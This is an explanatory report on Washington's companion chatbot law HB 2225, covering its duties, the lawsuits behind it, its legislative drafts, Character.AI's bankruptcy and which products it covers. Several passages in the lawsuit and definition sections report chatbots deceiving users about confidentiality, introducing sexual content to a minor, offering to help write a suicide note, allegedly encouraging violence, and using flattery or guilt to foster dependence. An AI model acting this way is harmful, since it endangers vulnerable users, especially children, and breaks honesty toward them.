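# Washington State's Companion Chatbot Law (HB 2225)

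## What is Washington's companion chatbot law, and what prompted it?

House Bill 2225 (HB 2225) is a Washington State law on AI companion chatbots, which can sustain a relationship with a user. Governor Bob Ferguson signed it on March 24, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The enacted text, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), places five main duties on companies that offer these chatbots. They must tell users that the chatbot is artificial at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours during it. They must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human. For minors, they must give the reminder at least every hour and take reasonable measures to prevent sexual content and techniques that draw a child into an emotional relationship. They must also run a crisis protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts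 or self-harm and directing the user to help. Finally, they must publish the details of that protocol and the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year.

HB 2225 is now law, though it is still known by its bill number. A bill is a proposal that normally becomes law when both chambers of the legislature pass it and the governor signs it. The provisions of HB 2225 form a new chapter in Title 19 of the Revised Code of Washington, the state's collected statutes.

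The duties fall on the "operator", which means anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to users in Washington or controls their access to it. This includes a California company with users in Seattle. Several of the duties require only "reasonable measures", so one bad reply from a chatbot does not by itself prove that the operator broke the law. The extra protections for minors apply if the chatbot is directed to minors or if the operator "knows" that the user is under 18. Lawyers call that second condition actual knowledge, and a suspicion that the company never followed up may not meet it.

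The last term is the private right of action, which lets an injured person sue without waiting for a government agency. HB 2225 provides one indirectly, by treating every violation as a breach of the state's Consumer Protection Act. Critics wanted enforcement left to state regulators and asked Ferguson to veto part of the bill, but he signed it unchanged, according to Axios' *Washington to require AI labels and set limits on chatbots*.

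### What a companion chatbot is

Companion chatbots and other chatbots run on the same kind of language model, a program that composes replies from patterns it has learned in text. They differ mostly in what companies build around the model.

A companion chatbot app gives its model a persona, which is a written description of a character with a name, a history and a manner of speaking, and the model answers as that character. Characters on Character.AI, the service at the centre of the first lawsuits, have included celebrities, children's cartoon figures and self-described psychologists, therapists and doctors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

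Companion apps also make users feel they are talking to someone who remembers. A language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so the app stores what the user wrote and sends some of it, or a summary, to the model with each new message. People talk with a single Character.AI character for weeks or months, and the company keeps every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

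A companion chatbot's replies can also mirror the user's mood, offer affection or invite confidences. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test by two consumer groups in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised that anything the tester shared would stay "just between you and me". The company was storing the chats and put them up for sale within the year. A chatbot can also prompt the user to come back, for example by saying it is there for support or by expressing sadness when the user tries to leave. HB 2225 lists both among the manipulative engagement techniques that operators must try to keep away from minors.

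Like dedicated companion apps, general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can draw on earlier conversations and answer patiently at any hour. In a poll described in Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026), 27% of US adult internet users had significant emotional or social interactions with such assistants, and a third of those users considered the chatbot a friend. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,000 adults in May 2026 and drew from them a representative sample of 1,000 regular AI users, according to the Korean news report *사람보다 네가 더 좋아""…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대* (김, 2026).

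That figure counts people, so it isn't directly comparable with estimates based on messages. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection. Someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes and spreadsheet formulas all week and confides in it on Sunday night would count fully in the poll but barely change the share of messages. This overlap between practical and personal use matters for HB 2225 because the law's definition of a companion chatbot depends on whether a system is able to sustain a relationship.

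### How many people use them

The newest nationally representative figures on American children's AI use come from the Youth AI Safety Institute. Its *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), which the advocacy group Common Sense Media published on October 27, surveyed 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. Among teenagers, 77% had used AI in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly. Nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, though the most popular chatbots officially require users to be 13. Only 11% of the teenagers who used AI said they enjoyed it "a lot".

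Those numbers cover any kind of use. The JED Foundation, a mental health group, asked more directly about emotional use in a survey of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), published on October 30, reports that 90% had used a chatbot, and nearly two-thirds used one both for schoolwork and as a companion or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. That category is wide and can include uses that don't resemble a relationship. For example, one 15-year-old told NPR that he kept asking ChatGPT whether his grades would survive a chemistry test. An international Gallup survey asked more than 16,000 young people the narrower question of whether they had an AI companion, and 33% said yes, according to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), an excerpt from a November report by the news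 site 404 Media. About 93% of the same group had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those with an AI companion also had human friends.

Two surveys show steep growth in US adults' use of chatbots and large language models, but their estimates differ. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of US adults in an Elon University poll of May 14–18, 2026, said they had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026), published in June, reports that the Pew Research Center put chatbot use at 49% of US adults, up from 33% two years earlier. The Elon figure is higher even though it covers only a single week, which suggests that the surveys' samples or wording differ in some way that matters.

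### The lawsuits

At the signing, Ferguson said the chatbot rules were partly a response to stories of teenagers "turning to these chatbots in times of distress" before ending their lives. The best known is that of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in 2024 after a long relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company late that year, alleging that its chatbots fostered an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship with her son, reinforced his suicidal thoughts and contributed to his death. In May 2025 a federal judge let the case proceed, declining at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

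Other families followed, including that of Cynthia Montoya of Colorado, whose daughter Juliana began talking to Character.AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide in November 2023. Investigators found on Juliana's phone that chatbots had introduced sexual content she had not invited, and that she had at first asked them to stop, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026). She later confided in a different chatbot about severe mental health problems. Character.AI settled with Juliana's family, Setzer's family and others in January 2026, two months before Ferguson signed HB 2225. The sum is undisclosed, according to Harrison Dupré's *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (2026). Because the cases settled, no jury considered whether the product caused the deaths.

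The lawsuits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, are ongoing. NPR reports that Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT, which had offered to help write his suicide note. His family is suing OpenAI. Because ChatGPT is a general assistant, the Raine case extended concern about companion apps to the products that most people use. A case against Google extended that concern to adults. The family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in October 2025, alleges that he developed a relationship with Gemini and that it encouraged him to commit acts of mass violence. Google responded that AI models are not perfect and that Gemini had referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline. If it did, the referral alone did not prevent his death, which matters because Washington's law relies on referrals.

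By September 2026, NPR had counted at least 75 suits in federal and state courts over alleged harm from chatbots, many of them involving children. California has consolidated many of the private cases against OpenAI into a single coordinated proceeding in San Francisco (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). One recent addition concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED that ChatGPT led the boy to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer, and that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026). As of December 1, whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible for such deaths was still an open question.

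State governments have also sued. Florida filed against OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states' main charge is that OpenAI promoted its products as safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The states also cite the flattery and imitated emotion in some ChatGPT models as evidence that OpenAI set out to make users dependent. HB 2225 targets similar conduct, but these states are relying on laws that were not written with companion chatbots in mind.

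### What the legislature found

The first section of HB 2225 sets out the legislature's reasons for the law. The legislature acknowledges that companion chatbots "may offer benefits, such as accessible emotional support and engagement", but warns that they can hold long, personalised conversations that adapt to the user's emotions and may influence the user's beliefs, feelings and behaviour. It sees a greater risk for minors that the line between human and machine will blur, which could lead to emotional dependency, exposure to sexual material, or reinforcement of thoughts of self-harm or suicide. It also finds that chatbots differ from social media and video games in being "uniquely capable of imitating empathy, affection, or intimacy". Its stated aims include user dignity, psychological safety and "responsible innovation".

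The legislature cites no studies for these claims, and the evidence available at the end of 2026 supports them only in part. Some evidence supports the benefits: in the Elon University poll, half of the people who used chatbots for personal or emotional matters said that it made them feel better when they were stressed or upset. But *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) reports that, in a Pew survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, more people said chatbots hurt those who use them for social and mental health support than said chatbots help them.

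The JED Foundation found that students who turned to AI in emotional distress were more likely to report poor mental health and a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts. Its head of research, Kayla Anderson, cautioned that the data cannot show whether the AI use or the poor mental health came first, since a child already in distress has more reason to open a chatbot. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data from other researchers suggest each may contribute to the other.

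Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment, which can separate cause from effect better than a survey can. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The fourteen-day group ended up less lonely and spent more time with other people, and the drop in loneliness lasted at least two weeks after they went back to AI. But 84.4% of the participants used AI mostly for productivity, so the experiment provides little evidence about companionship. If the result holds up, some of the social harm from chatbots comes from ordinary use that HB 2225 does not regulate.

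### What became of Character.AI

Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021. In 2025, as the lawsuits mounted, the company barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In October 2026 it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Harrison Dupré points out that the company had also never brought in enough cash to cover the cost of running its platform.

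On October 14, a bipartisan group of 40 attorneys general, including Washington's Nick Brown, filed a notice in Character.AI's bankruptcy case, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General's *AG Brown seeks consumer protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. They were worried about the children and the data. They noted that the limits on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them.

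In November the coalition, by then 41 states (Washington included) and the District of Columbia, objected to the terms of the sale. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) reports that the assets included chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The states argued that the buyer would not have to honour users' requests to delete their data. The court had already ordered, at the states' urging, the appointment of a privacy ombudsman to review the sale. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the lead bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was formed one day before its bid.

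Smirks and Pangs still won the auction, with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney will pay $20 million for certain other assets, including a licence to some of the technology. Character.AI said in its announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), that no under-18 users' accounts or data would pass to the buyer. The court has set a hearing on the sales for December 7 and 8, and Character.AI expects to close them around December 31, 2026.

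HB 2225 takes effect the next day. If the sale closes on time and the platform stays open to people in Washington, Smirks and Pangs will be an operator under the law almost from its first day of ownership. It will have to maintain a crisis protocol and provide protections for any user it knows is a minor. It would not have to keep teenagers out of open-ended chat, because HB 2225 sets conditions on companion chatbots for minors but does not ban them.

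## How did the bill pass, and what changed on the way?

HB 2225 became law twelve weeks after its sponsor filed it. Legislators rewrote most of its operative provisions in the first seven weeks and changed little after that. They also removed several provisions they had added earlier. One of these required a warning that the chatbot is not a health care professional, which some news coverage of the signing still described as law.

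### The January drafts

Representative Lisa Callan, a Democrat, prefiled the bill on December 31, 2025, before the session opened on January 12. The first text, the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2225* (2025), lists 30 other sponsors and records that Governor Ferguson requested the bill. Ferguson had made it one of his top priorities for the session, according to OPB's *Washington lawmakers move forward with guardrails on AI detection, chatbots* (2026). Beau Perschbacher, a senior policy adviser to Ferguson, told a committee that the governor's office had partly modelled the bill on a California law passed in 2025, Government Technology reports.

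The House Committee on Technology, Economic Development, and Veterans heard HB 2225 on January 14, together with HB 1170, on labelling AI-generated media, and HB 2157, on high-risk AI (Washington State Legislature, *Committee Documents*, 2026). At hearings during the session, parents, mental health advocates, researchers and former technology workers spoke in favour of the chatbot rules. Jackson Munko, a teenage student from Kirkland, told legislators that he had watched loved ones struggle with suicidality.

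The technology industry mostly avoided outright opposition. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, registered its position on the Senate version of the bill as "other". In its letter of January 21, CCIA (2026), the association shared the goal of protecting children but objected to much of the drafting. The original definition of a companion chatbot depended partly on whether it asked "personal or emotion-based questions", and the association feared that this could cover customer service bots and wellness apps. It also complained that the bill gave examples of manipulative engagement techniques without defining the term. It warned that companies that could not tell what the law prohibited might cut off minors altogether, and that enforcement under the Consumer Protection Act would increase the legal risk.

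On January 23, the House committee replaced the whole text with a substitute by Representative Brianna Thomas. The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) was stricter than the original in most respects. It extended the protections for minors to any chatbot "directed to minors", whether or not the operator knew a user's age. It also made the reminders to minors hourly and added the medical-advice warning.

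Representative Stephanie Barnard, the committee's senior Republican, had offered a rival substitute and an amendment to Thomas's. Jon Pincus, who runs a privacy newsletter, urged the committee to reject both because they weakened enforcement. In *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*, he also wanted the limits on manipulation to cover adults. The fullest account of the committee's decision is Citizen Portal's *Committee advances AI "companion chatbot" substitute after rejecting private-rights amendment* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the meeting. According to that summary, Barnard's amendment would have let only the attorney general sue, which she argued would spare the courts many weak private cases. The committee rejected it on a voice vote and approved Thomas's substitute by seven votes to three.

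### The Senate twin

Senator Lisa Wellman, also a Democrat, had filed a matching bill, SB 5984, on January 6. Legislators often file matching bills in both chambers, though only one needs to pass. Pincus, in *SB 5984 (AI Companion Chatbots)*, guessed that the purpose here was flexibility, since either chamber could run short of time for floor votes late in the session.

Most of the changes that the House made to HB 2225 in February first appeared in SB 5984, which never became law. The Senate committee's January 30 version, the Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 5984* (2026), was close to Thomas's substitute and included the medical-advice warning. On February 12 the full Senate adopted a "striker" by Wellman, an amendment that replaces a bill's entire text, and passed the bill 38–11. The resulting Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 5984*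 (2026) already had the definition of a companion chatbot that is now law, along with the full list of eight manipulative techniques, but it no longer included the medical-advice warning.

Five days later the House adopted a striker to HB 2225 by Callan that matched the Senate's text almost word for word, then passed the bill 69–28, according to FastDemocracy's *Concerning regulation of artificial intelligence companion chatbots*. That was the last day for the House to send its own bills to the Senate. Democrats held 59 of the 98 House seats, so at least ten Republicans must have voted yes. Barnard was one of them. She had proposed three more amendments on the floor. The House adopted one and rejected another, and she withdrew the third.

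On February 20, the Senate committee approved HB 2225 without a hearing while, at the same hour, the House committee took testimony on SB 5984. At the House hearing, William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University, Jared Moore of Stanford and independent researcher Eric Lin urged the bill's supporters to go further. All three discussed the fact that the limits on manipulation protected only minors, Pincus reports. Agnew based his case on chat logs that showed severe harm to adults, according to Citizen Portal's *Washington committee hears experts and students on bill* (2026), another AI-generated summary. The legislature didn't take up the idea of extending the limits to adults, and the enacted law applies them only to minors.

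A smaller request at the same hearing fared better. The Washington State PTA, which represents parents and teachers, supported the bill but asked for a narrow exemption for classroom tools that do not simulate companionship. The version of HB 2225 that the House had passed contained a much wider exemption. It excluded educational entities, and chatbots used specifically for educational purposes, from the definition of an operator, so a school would have had no duties under the law even if its chatbot behaved like a companion.

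Wellman's Senate floor amendment on March 6 replaced the broad exclusion with an exemption for narrowly tailored tools that support specific learning objectives and do not offer open-ended companionship. It also widened the exemption for video game bots to cover gaming systems and applications, and changed "harm" to "self-harm" in three places. Without the change to "self-harm", the crisis protocol would have had to detect "expressions of harm", which could include threats against other people. The Senate rejected an amendment by Matt Boehnke, the senior Republican on its committee, and passed the bill 43–5, with Boehnke voting in favour.

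Because the Senate had changed the text, the House had to vote again. It accepted the changes on March 11 and passed the bill 74–21, five more votes than in February. The session ended the next day. SB 5984 had cleared the House committee but never reached the House floor, and the legislature sent it back to the Senate Rules Committee (LegiList, *SB 5984*).

### The four texts compared

The table compares the original bill, Thomas's substitute, the text the Washington State Legislature printed after the House vote in February, and the enacted law.

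| Provision | Original (December 31) | Committee substitute (January 23) | House-passed (February 17) | Enacted (signed March 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of a companion chatbot | Simulates a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted personal questions and keeping up a personal dialogue | Same features, with all three expressly required | Gives adaptive, human-like responses and is able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions | Same as House-passed |
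| Exemption for general-purpose models | Yes, unless a company offers the model as a companion or it behaves as one | Same as original | None | None |
| When disclosure is due | Only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person; then at the start, every three hours and at each new session | Always, at the same times | Always, at the start and every three hours | Same as House-passed |
| Medical-advice warning | None | Yes, if the user seeks mental or other medical advice | None | None |
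| Meaning of "knows" | No definition | Broad definition that includes the operator's own inferences about age | No definition | No definition |
| Manipulative techniques listed | Three | Four | Eight | Eight |
| Notices to minors | At the start, every three hours and at each new session | At the start, every hour and at each new session | At the start and every hour | Same as House-passed |
| Annual report to the attorney general | None | Yes | None | None |
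| Education exemption | None | Educational entities, chatbots used specifically for education and narrowly focused educational tools | Educational entities and chatbots used specifically for education | Only narrow, curriculum-aligned tools without open-ended companionship |

Three of the substitute's additions lasted less than four weeks. The medical-advice warning would have required the operator to tell a user who sought such advice that the chatbot was not a health care professional and that the user should not rely on it for that purpose. It was the part of the bill most directly aimed at chatbots that pose as therapists. The enacted law requires an operator to disclose that the chatbot is not human, but a user can know that and still take its medical advice.

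The definition of "knows" covered any information or inference about a user's age that the operator already had. If a company had guessed that a user was 15 in order to choose advertisements, it would have "known" that the user was a minor. The definition did not require companies to collect anything new. The enacted law lacks this definition and leaves open whether such a guess counts as knowledge.

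The original bill required operators to publish the number of crisis referrals they made each year. Thomas's substitute would have had them report that number to the attorney general instead, but the February text restored publication. Losing the report is less serious than it seems, because the attorney general can read the published figure under the enacted law, though operators do not have to submit it to a state agency.

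A February rewrite also removed the exemption for general-purpose models, which would have protected a company that builds a language model but does not offer it as a companion. Perschbacher defended the deletion at the February 20 hearing as a way to reduce ambiguity, according to Citizen Portal's summary. The same rewrite took "develops" out of the definition of an operator, so a company that builds a model but neither offers a companion chatbot nor controls access to one probably still falls outside the law.

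The February text also loosened three of the operators' duties, a change that may matter more than any in the table. The January texts required operators to "prohibit" manipulative techniques with minors, and Thomas's substitute required them to "prohibit and prevent" a chatbot from claiming to be human. Under a literal reading, a single bad reply could have broken those rules. The February text required only "reasonable measures" on both points and on content about self-harm. It also narrowed the self-harm duty. The January texts covered any description of self-harm, which might have included a frank answer to a worried parent, while the enacted law covers descriptions of how to commit it.

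### Who shaped the outcome

The industry got some of the changes it had asked for in the bill's wording but none in its enforcement. Legislators removed the phrase about emotion-based questions and the "reasonable person" test, which the trade association had called too subjective. But the section that makes every violation a breach of the Consumer Protection Act is identical in all four texts. The association had also complained that the list of manipulative techniques was open-ended. Legislators made the list longer but still introduced it with "including", which leaves it open-ended.

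TechNet, another technology trade group, said at the February 20 hearing that it would not oppose the bill, though its members were worried about private lawsuits, according to Citizen Portal's summary. Retailers wanted to be sure the law would not cover the ordinary chatbots on their websites. Their lobby worked with Callan and the governor's office on this and ended up neutral, according to Washington Retail's *AI bills signed into law as Olympia's focus on artificial intelligence grows* (2026). The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, still found the definitions vague in late February. Wellman responded to the industry's objections to AI regulation by saying that companies had gone unchecked for too long with products that "have the power to do real, incredible damage", OPB reports.

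Of the advocacy groups, the Transparency Coalition has claimed the most influence. Two technology entrepreneurs, Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha, founded the Seattle nonprofit, according to GeekWire's *Seattle tech leaders launch nonprofit to push for greater transparency*. Its early concern was the lack of rules on the data companies use to train AI models. Eleveld is its chief executive, and Jaisimha testified for HB 2225. The nonprofit has a separate lobbying arm. The group's fundraising page, *Support us*, lists Washington among ten priority states.

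That page also claims that the group's testimony "opens minds and turns votes". KIRO 7's *Washington governor signs two AI safety bills into law* credits the Coalition with policy and technical expertise on both HB 2225 and HB 1170 as they moved through the legislature. This is plausible, but the drafts don't show who supplied which wording. The governor's office wrote the request, California's law was part of the model, and Thomas told the committee that the governor's office and the PTA had given input on her substitute. The Coalition clearly took part, but it is hard to tell how much it changed the bill.

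### HB 1170 and the bills that failed

HB 1170 took longer to pass. Representative Clyde Shavers presented it to a House committee in January 2025 with another AI transparency bill, and Jaisimha testified for both, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Two AI transparency bills get first hearing in Washington legislature*. The committee had a revised version before it at the January 14, 2026 hearing. *Washington passes new AI laws to crack down on misinformation, protect minors* (Nickelsburg, 2026) reports that Ferguson asked legislators to write HB 1170, but the bill was already a year old when the 2026 session began.

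Washington Retail first opposed HB 1170 but moved to neutral after Shavers worked with it and other business groups on a text that focused on large providers. A late addition also required government agencies to tell people when they are interacting with certain AI systems. Katy Ruckle, the state's chief privacy officer, called this a surprise in *March 2026 Privacy Points* (Ruckle, 2026). Her office had to start training public employees in the new duties the following month.

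HB 2157 was the broadest of the three AI bills at the January 14 hearing. It would have regulated the development, deployment and use of "high-risk" AI, which usually means systems that help decide things like who gets a job or a loan. The committee had a proposed substitute ready when it met on January 23, but the Washington State Legislature's record of that meeting marks the bill "NO ACTION", and it did not pass. Another bill, which would have created civil liability for suicides linked to AI systems, did not get a vote in either chamber, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ferguson signs AI protection bills as public increasingly embraces the technology*.

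### The signing

Ferguson signed HB 2225 and HB 1170 on March 24. He called AI a "wonderful technology" with a lot of potential for the state, but said that without guardrails like these, young people were more likely to form harmful emotional relationships with chatbots. He said he spoke partly as governor and partly "as the father of teenage twins who grapple with this". On HB 1170, he said he considered himself reasonably discerning but still found it "virtually impossible" to tell whether something on his phone was real.

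The House removed a health care disclaimer from HB 2225 five weeks before Governor Ferguson signed it, but some news coverage still described the disclaimer as part of the law. KIRO 7, a Seattle television station, reported that the law requires operators to tell people who seek mental or medical advice that the chatbot is not a health care professional. MyBellinghamNow's *Gov. Ferguson signs over 40 bills in Olympia this week* also listed a health care disclaimer among the new requirements.

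## Which chatbots and companies does it cover?

HB 2225 covers dedicated companion apps and probably covers general assistants, such as ChatGPT, that can remember a user from one conversation to the next. It excludes simple smart speakers, narrow classroom tools and most customer service bots on shop websites. Many other products are hard to classify, largely because the main definition depends on the word "relationship", which the law does not define.

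### The definition

Under the Washington State Legislature's definition, an AI companion chatbot is an AI system that people use through a "natural language interface". It must respond to them in an adaptive and human-like way, "including by exhibiting anthropomorphic features". It must also be "able to sustain a relationship" over more than one interaction.

Most of these terms exclude very few chatbots. The law defines AI as machine learning, in which developers use data to train statistical models, so it doesn't cover a support bot that walks customers through a menu of scripted answers. A natural language interface accepts ordinary written or spoken language. A response is adaptive if it changes with what the user wrote, so any chatbot that runs on a language model gives adaptive responses.

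Anthropomorphic features are human traits, such as a name, a voice or a claim to have feelings. The word "including" suggests that these traits are one way for responses to be human-like rather than a separate requirement, so a company probably couldn't avoid the law just by not giving its chatbot a name or persona.

Whether a chatbot is covered therefore depends almost entirely on the phrase about relationships. "Able to" refers to what the system can do, so the company's purpose and advertising do not matter. An assistant sold for writing emails can meet the definition even if most customers use it only for that. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for privacy professionals, describes the law as covering chatbots "designed to" sustain a relationship. The law does not use that wording, which would exempt any company that could show it had designed its product for something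 else.

In *Chatbot Definitional Approaches*, Gluck and Fryc (2026) sort state and federal definitions of companion chatbots by whether they depend on a system's capability, its behaviour or its developer's intent. Their comparison, from February, lists HB 2225 under behaviour, which fits the original bill, but the enacted wording belongs under capability.

"Relationship" can mean simply that one party keeps track of who the other is and what happened last time, as a bank does with a regular customer. It can also mean attachment or intimacy. An assistant that remembers someone's job, dog and next deadline can sustain the first kind of relationship without pretending to feel affection.

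Two other parts of the law suggest that a "relationship" need not be emotional. The rules for minors refer to an "emotional relationship", and the adjective would add nothing if every relationship were emotional. The exclusion for business bots also treats sustaining a relationship and producing emotional outputs as separate things.

But the legislature's findings are about "digital companionship", and a program wouldn't ordinarily be called a companion just because it remembers a shipping address. Before the bill existed, the state's technology agency, WaTech (2025), used something closer to the thick sense in slides that described companion chatbots as systems that retain a user's history, express emotion-like responses and sustain an ongoing personal dialogue.

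The law does not define "interaction" either, but its disclosure rules require a notice at the beginning of "the interaction" and further notices while it continues for hours, so an interaction seems to be a whole session rather than a single message. To sustain a relationship across several sessions, a system needs some kind of memory, even if it is only a saved conversation that the user reopens. A company that lets users switch memory off still offers a system that can remember, but one that offers no memory and saves no conversations has a much better case for being outside the law.

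### The four exclusions

The law excludes four kinds of chatbot, each under certain conditions. A product that fails those conditions counts as a companion chatbot only if it also meets the main definition.

**Business bots.** This exclusion covers a bot that a business uses "only" for its operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research, technical assistance or customer service. The bot must also not sustain a relationship across interactions "and" generate outputs that are "likely to elicit emotional responses in the user". The exclusion for voice devices has almost the same condition, but with "or" in place of "and".

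The choice between "and" and "or" changes which products are excluded. Read literally, "does not do A and B" rules out only doing both, while "does not do A or B" rules out doing either. A shop's service bot that remembers the same person for years but never produces anything that would stir a feeling keeps its exclusion, because it does only one of the two things. A smart speaker that behaves the same way loses its exclusion.

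Pinto and Nalaschi (2026) read the business exclusion this literally in *Washington Legislature Passes Consumer-Facing Interactive AI Bill*, an analysis for the law firm Troutman, but a court might not. In everyday English, "the café doesn't serve beer and wine" usually means it serves neither, and legislators had no obvious reason to be stricter with a kitchen speaker than with a shop's bot.

Still, courts normally assume that different words in neighbouring provisions have different meanings. The literal reading also gives the exclusion a broader effect. Pinto and Nalaschi point out that "sustain a relationship" repeats part of the main definition. If a business bot lost its exclusion just by sustaining a relationship, the exclusion would apply only to bots that could sustain one but never did.

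On the literal reading, then, whether the law covers a business bot that remembers its customers depends on the emotional test, which is vague. Pinto and Nalaschi object that the law does not specify what counts as emotional or who measures it. A message refusing a refund may well make a customer angry. If anger counts, almost any service bot could fail the test, so a court would probably look for something closer to attachment or distress.

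**Video game bots.** The bot must be a feature of a video game or of a gaming system or application, and it must keep to replies about that game, system or application. It must also be one that "cannot" discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or maintain a dialogue on unrelated topics. "Cannot" is a strict requirement for a character that runs on a language model, because developers often keep such a character on topic with instructions that players can sometimes get it to ignore. If a player can get the character to talk about depression, it can discuss mental health, whatever its instructions. A game whose story deals with depression could fail the condition even if the character always keeps to the plot.

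The law's exclusion for voice devices covers only a "stand-alone consumer electronic device" that works as a speaker and voice command interface. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists "general virtual assistants" among the exclusions. That is too broad, because an assistant in a phone app or web browser is not a stand-alone device.

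The law excludes **educational tools** only if they are "narrowly tailored", schools or other instructors use them in their teaching, they are designed solely to support specific objectives in the curriculum, and they do not provide "open-ended conversational companionship". A general assistant that a school gives its pupils is not narrowly tailored, so this exclusion doesn't cover it. Earlier drafts had a much wider exemption, for tools "used specifically for educational purposes and educational entities". The education news site K-12 Dive reported that exemption, but the Senate removed those words before the bill passed.

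### Operators and users

An operator is anyone who makes a companion chatbot available in Washington or controls access to it. The definition sets no minimum number of users or revenue, so a two-person start-up has the same duties as Google. It also has no exception for nonprofits or free services. By contrast, Gluck and Fryc list bills in Utah and Nebraska that would apply only to chatbots with at least a million monthly active users, and HB 1170 applies only to large providers.

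A user is a natural person who interacts with the chatbot "for personal use" and is not an operator, a developer or an agent of either. Pinto and Nalaschi conclude that the law does not cover AI that employees use for internal business purposes or that one business supplies to another. The law can therefore cover an assistant when someone uses it on their phone but not when they use it on their office laptop. It has no rule for mixed use, such as when an employee drafts contracts with the company's assistant and also talks to it about his divorce.

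It can also be unclear who a companion chatbot's operator is, because one company may train the language model, another may build the app, and a member of the public may write the character. The app company is clearly an operator, since it offers the chatbot and decides who can log in.

The model company usually sells access to the app company and has no dealings with the app's users. It has some control because it could cut the app off, but it does not decide who may talk to the chatbot. The legislature also deleted "develops" from the definition, which helps the model company's case. A model company that runs its own chatbot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, makes the chatbot available itself and cannot use this argument.

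It is less clear whether someone who writes a character counts as an operator. A person who publishes a character for strangers to talk to makes it available in a loose sense, but the law defines a companion chatbot as an AI "system", and a written persona is only a small part of one. The platform runs the model, stores the conversations and controls the accounts. Treating character writers as operators would also be odd because the law's definition of a user excludes operators. A 15-year-old who published a character on a platform could then lose the law's protections for minors.

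A chatbot can have more than one operator because the definition doesn't limit the number. The phrase "makes available", taken literally, might even cover an app store that distributes a companion app. That reading is impractical because an app store can't run a crisis protocol inside another company's product.

### Six products

The table applies the definition and the exclusions to six products that people in Washington might use.

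| Product | Does the law cover it? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Romance app | Covered | Removing its ability to sustain a relationship |
| General assistant with memory | Arguable, probably covered | A court deciding that "relationship" means an emotional bond |
| Shop's service bot that remembers customers | Arguable, probably not covered | A warm persona, or a court reading "and" as "or" |
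| Game character | Not covered if it can discuss only the game and no sensitive topics | An ability to discuss mental health or the player's own life |
| Smart speaker | Not covered if it only carries out commands | Memory combined with open-ended conversation |
| School tutor | Not covered if it keeps to the curriculum | A persona that also offers company |

The law clearly covers the romance app, which simulates a partner who remembers the user and fits none of the exclusions. Calling the app "entertainment" or restricting it to adults would not change this, because the definition doesn't depend on marketing and the law's basic duties apply to users of every age.

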